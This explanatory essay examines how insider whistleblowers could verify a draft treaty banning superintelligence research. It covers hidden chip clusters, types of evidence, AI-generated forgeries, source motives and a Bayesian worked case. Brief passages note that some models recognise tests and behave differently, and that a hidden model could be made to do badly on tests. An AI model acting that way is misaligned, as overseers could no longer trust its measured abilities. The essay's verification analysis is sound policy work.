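*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the rules harder to check. Applied research, such as work on medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues conceded that governments did not yet have the political will for it.

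The draft would protect anyone who "in good faith" provides "credible information" about a violation, including contractors, suppliers and officials. Employers could not punish them, non-disclosure agreements would not bind them, and member states would offer them and their families asylum. The draft does not promise payment. Scher and colleagues mention payment as an option but warn that it may look like paying citizens to defect.

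A credible report could lead to an inspection, and the country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the decision. But the decision requires a consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. The draft would apparently let either country block an inspection of its own laboratories. Each would also gather its own intelligence, which would help find a violation but would not give inspectors access to the site.

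*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how insiders could talk to inspectors even if their employer watches them closely. The developer would have to regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that a whistleblower would not stand out. Inside, employees could check the developer's official declarations about their own work. Someone who has never heard of a secret project may still notice that a declaration is false. If the developer sent impostors, any one of them could reveal the deception.

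In June 2026 Scher catalogued 28 ways of checking restrictions on AI research, and judged that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective at finding covert projects. The ranking is informal and not based on any test. One of the weaker methods is to have five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no banned research is under way. Scher expects this to fail against a highly competent violator, but it would give investigators named people to question later.

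These proposals barely address false reports. Scher does not discuss them. The draft treaty's article on insiders relies on the words "good faith" and "credible", but does not specify what makes information credible or what should happen when a report proves false. Baker and colleagues warn in a footnote that rewards could encourage fake allegations, and suggest paying only for information that is independently confirmed. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, likewise proposed rewards for verified information. Paying only for confirmed information discourages people who lie for money, but it would not stop a source sent by a rival state, who does not need the reward.

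### How AI research differs from a weapons program

Some useful AI experiments need very little computing power. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the technical advances behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The study found that developers had made about half of these advances with less computing power than eight H100s (Nvidia AI chips) provide. The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so such research could continue outside the monitoring system. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

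Building a stronger system takes much more, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones and the final training run needs a great many chips. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the draft's upper limit for a single training run. A covert project is therefore easiest to hide at the start. Scher suggests that inspectors check training runs on large, monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods, which could come from secret research elsewhere.

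Evidence can also disappear faster than in a weapons program. An AI experiment consists mostly of files, which an employee can copy to another country or delete within minutes, whereas a germ factory has tanks and drains that somebody must remove. But researchers tend to keep records because they need to know what they have already tried.

Forbidden and permitted work may look the same even to someone inside. An engineer might see AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) testing new ways to train a model. The draft treaty would probably ban this work if the model is for general use, but the work may be legal if the model only reads X-rays. The engineer could describe the experiments accurately without knowing what the model was for.

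Large AI projects have so far had many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues count 287 people whom OpenAI credited with work on GPT-4 and 1,254 whom Google credited with work on Gemini. Scher expects that once AI systems are good enough at research, a project will need computing power but no human experts. Baker and colleagues think some people would remain, such as managers and the staff who build and maintain data centres. These people would know different things from a researcher. A technician could count the chips and hear the fans speed up at night, but might not know what the chips were computing.

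Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems to refuse forbidden work and report it. A developer could remove this training, but would need people to do so, and those people could reveal it. Investigators would still have to check a system's report as they would a person's, because the system might have mistaken a permitted experiment for a banned one, or someone might have staged an experiment to mislead it.

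### How large a hidden cluster could be

Physical searches work well only for large clusters. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of that size. They cite a program that searches satellite images for data centres, which found all those above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the four smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

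Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out a deliberately concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They acknowledge that their 10,000 figure rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may be better at detection.

Koopmanschap and Barten also worked out a rough ceiling from production figures. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in their data, researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. This limit is very loose, because a single cluster of that size would have to contain every missing chip. At the same rate of power use, it would also draw about a gigawatt, which would be extremely hard to conceal.

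The larger the alleged cluster, the more a failed search should count against the claim. If an insider describes 200,000 chips in one building and satellite images show no suitable building, the claim is probably false or badly exaggerated. If the insider describes 300 chips in a rented warehouse, satellite images provide almost no evidence either way, and investigators would do better to ask where the chips came from. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, preferred tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips.

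### Evidence that could test a claim

Several kinds of record could support or undermine an insider's account, but each has weaknesses:

| Evidence | How a developer or accuser could falsify or evade it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Buy through shell companies, or list working chips as scrap | Clerical errors, breakages, resale |
| Power records | Alter meter data, or put the cluster inside a power plant | Cryptocurrency mining, refrigeration, factories |
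| Job logs | Edit the file, or give a banned job a harmless name | A permitted project that uses similar methods |
| Code histories | Change dates and authors, or keep the secret code elsewhere | Code written before the ban |
| Spending | Forge invoices, or pay through another firm | More customers for an existing model |
| Gains in model ability | Keep the stronger model hidden, or make it do badly on tests | Better instructions, or more computing time per answer |

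Chip records are most useful when a treaty requires them. The draft would require governments to update a register of monitored clusters at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, which would make it harder to pass off good chips as scrap. If an insider has copied serial numbers from a machine, investigators can check them against the register and the manufacturer's sales records. But a dishonest insider could copy real numbers from a declared cluster, so inspectors would still have to locate the chips.

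Power records can indicate roughly how much computing took place, but not what it was for. Data centres and cryptocurrency mines both use power at a nearly constant rate through the day, unlike offices. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States.

Job logs are more direct evidence of the alleged offence because they record which program ran, on which chips, for how long and at whose request. But a log can be faked, so investigators should compare it with records that its provider could not alter. Suppose a leaked log shows 500 H100s running for 40 hours. At about one kilowatt per chip, including cooling, they would have used roughly 20 megawatt-hours. If the electricity company's readings for those hours show no such load, the log is probably false or describes a different site. Matching readings would show only that the power was used,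 possibly for a permitted job. Inspectors could then rerun part of the job from the saved code and data to see whether they get the same results.

Programmers normally keep a history of every change to their code, with its date and author, but an administrator can rewrite this history. Scher mentions a stronger version, in which a developer regularly adds its code to a digitally signed ledger that inspectors can audit later. The ledger would expose changes to old entries but not code the developer never entered, so a clean ledger does little to refute an insider who says the secret work took place on separate machines.

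Spending records may show that a project is too large for its supposed purpose. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion on computing for weather simulations. Accounts can be forged, but doing so involves accountants, suppliers and banks, whose own records may not match.

An unexplained jump in a model's abilities might mean that its developer has made a forbidden advance. Scher regards this only as a reason to investigate further, because researchers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities from the computing power and data used to make it. A new way of phrasing questions can sometimes make an old model perform much better. Some models also recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. If the developer keeps the whole project secret, outsiders have no model to test.

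### False documents made with AI

Convincing forgeries used to require skill or the help of an intelligence service. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer, argues that AI now lets almost anyone make them. Mulligan describes how a source could give a language model the names of colleagues, the structure of their organisation and their own earlier reports, and ask for a plausible new story. If the source ran the model on a private computer, no AI company would have a record of it. AI can also produce fake photographs, recordings and documents to support the story.

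This weakens two traditional reasons for believing a source: technical detail and consistency. Al-Janabi had to remember what he had told the Germans, but a fabricator with an AI assistant could prepare hundreds of pages of job logs with consistent dates. A dishonest AI engineer would be especially good at this, because they would have seen real logs and would know what mistakes an expert looks for.

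Investigators should therefore judge a document mainly by where they got it. A screenshot from the accuser is much weaker evidence than the original file from the data centre's operator, particularly if the accuser could not have had access to that file. Detection software may catch some forgeries, but Mulligan notes that methods of evading it are improving too.

Convincing forgeries also help a guilty developer, who can dismiss genuine leaked records as AI-generated. Mulligan thinks human sources will become more valuable as false material spreads, partly because an insider can say which records are real. That is plausible if investigators have independent evidence of the insider's honesty. If they rely on the same records to establish it, their reasoning is circular.

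### Who gains from the claim and who presents it

Company shares can give an AI insider a reason to keep quiet or to make an accusation. An engineer who still owns shares in the accused developer stands to lose money if regulators close the project, which makes the accusation more believable. Kokotajlo's accusation was more believable for a similar reason, because he gave up shares to speak freely. An engineer who has sold the shares, bet on their price falling, or joined a competitor that pays in its own shares may profit from the accusation. Investigators should ask for the dates of these transactions and of any complaints or disputes at work.

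Mulligan writes that many potential sources are uneasy about their own work on AI, and that some care far more about the danger to humanity than about competition between countries. People with such fears may mistake a routine experiment for the beginning of a catastrophe, so questioners should separate what a source saw from what the source concluded. Mulligan advises American case officers to tell these people that only the United States can ensure that AI is developed carefully. This argument might win over honest sources, but it also lets them know what kind of story about a foreign laboratory the officer would welcome.

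Other people may have shaped the account before it reaches an inspector:

- **Rival firms** could gain customers and staff if the accused developer had to stop work. Their engineers may also be the people best able to recognise a banned method, so investigators should use their technical advice but get the evidence elsewhere.
- **Campaign groups** may want a stricter treaty. As with the Iraqi National Congress, investigators should ask how many insiders the group spoke to and what the others said.
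- **Journalists** can protect a source and find others. But early publication warns the developer, and five unnamed employees in a news story may all have heard about the project from the same engineer.
- **Lawyers** keep insiders out of prison, but a lawyer who takes a share of any reward does better from a serious violation. A polished statement may also turn "I assumed" into "I observed". Notes that the source made before hiring the lawyer are better evidence.

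A rival state has the most to gain from a planted report. It could use an inspection to look inside a competitor's laboratory, or use the accusation as an excuse to leave the treaty. A state planning a secret project could also plant false reports about its own sites to use up the 20 inspections a year that the draft allows on its territory. Investigators should check the source's background for unexplained travel, payments and contacts. A clean check would not rule out deception, because a state could have let an honest engineer find false files.

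### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI developer tells inspectors that the company runs 600 undeclared H100s in a leased warehouse. She says AI agents there invent and test new training methods day and night. She twice saw their list of tasks while repairing a storage fault. She does not know who ordered the work.

Before hearing her, the inspectors put the chance that this developer had such a project at 2 per cent. They have little to base this on. Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but that is an estimate of how much work would continue, not how many developers would cheat.

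The inspectors confirm her job and her two visits, and find no link to a competitor or foreign government. They judge that they would be ten times as likely to hear this account if the project existed as if it did not. They do not choose a higher ratio because she may have misunderstood a permitted project. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the project exists rise from 1:49 to 10:49, a probability of about 17 per cent.

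That is enough to protect her and begin a focused investigation, but not to accuse the company publicly or punish it. Baker and colleagues would respond to ambiguous evidence first by requesting clarification, and the draft treaty would give a government five days to provide it. This makes sense when two registers disagree about a number of chips, but here it would give the developer five days to delete files. The inspectors should first collect records from outsiders, such as the landlord, the electricity company and the chip seller. If they cannot get any, a surprise inspection could still be worthwhile at 17 per cent, since a mistaken one would do little harm.

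In this case the separate firm that maintains the warehouse's computers provides its own job logs. They show thousands of short training runs, each slightly different from the last, and the electricity readings match them. The engineer had no access to either set of records. The inspectors judge the logs 20 times as probable if the banned project exists:

10/49 × 20 = 200/49, or about 4 to 1

The probability is now about 80 per cent. If the engineer had supplied the logs herself, the inspectors might have given them a ratio of only 3, and the probability would be 38 per cent. The result also depends on the prior. With the original two ratios, a prior of 0.5 per cent would give 50 per cent, and a prior of 10 per cent would give 96 per cent.

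At an 80 per cent probability that the claim is true, the inspectors should enter the warehouse immediately, switch off the cluster and copy its disks. Baker and colleagues reserve such pauses for extreme cases because of their cost, but stopping 600 chips for a few days would cost far less than stopping a whole company. Sanctions should wait, because there is still a one in five chance that the claim is false and the inspection may soon settle the matter.

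The 24 hours' notice in the draft could spoil that inspection by allowing time to wipe the disks. Officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime, which would make it hard to remove 600 chips but would not prevent deletion. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of finding proof of a real project, finding nothing would reduce the probability that the project exists from 80 to 29 per cent. If deletion had cut their chance of finding proof to 50 per cent, the probability would fall only to 67 per cent, and the dispute would continue.

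People who think superintelligence could cause human extinction may object that 80 per cent is far too cautious a standard for strong action. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10 per cent risk of extinction as unacceptable, and their draft would permit sabotage or military strikes, as a last resort, on "credible evidence" of a serious violation. The threshold for acting does become very low when failing to act could lead to extinction. But a strike should be judged only by how much more of the danger it would remove than an inspection would. Destroying 600 chips would remove little of it if the developer had copied its code elsewhere, and a mistaken strike on a nuclear-armed country could kill millions. The objection is a strong argument for fast inspections and temporary shutdowns, but it would justify force only if the accused state refused access and the project seemed close to success.

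### For and against relying on insiders

Insiders could help immediately, while many technical methods of monitoring chips still need years of development. Insiders may also be the only people who can explain what a small cluster is for. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programs as very useful for international checks on clusters of every size from 16 to 100,000 H100s, and satellites as very useful only for those with at least 10,000. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they fit the physical evidence. Scher adds that whistleblowing intrudes little on people who obey the rules, whereas a government could use some other methods, such as employee-monitoring software, for political repression.

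Even the possibility of a leak may deter a developer. Every extra engineer, supplier or electrician increases the risk, so the developer may have to keep the project smaller and slower than it would like.

The first argument against relying on insiders is that the developer can choose who knows. It can hire loyal people, divide the work so that few understand it, and watch those who do. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the value of whistleblowers and interviews depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. A treaty that relied mainly on insiders would also favour secretive states, whose citizens risk far more by talking than an engineer in a democracy does. Inspectors might then hear of many small violations in open countries and none in closed ones, and misjudge who was cheating.

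Automation can reduce the number of people who know about a secret project, which makes a lack of reports weaker evidence that no project exists. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. If 300 people know, the chance of at least one report is about 95 per cent, so a year without reports is good evidence that no such project exists. If only ten people know, the chance is just under 10 per cent, and a year without reports is very weak evidence. Inspectors who rely on insiders would therefore have to increase their checks on chips and training runs as AI systems take over the research, even if nobody has reported anything.
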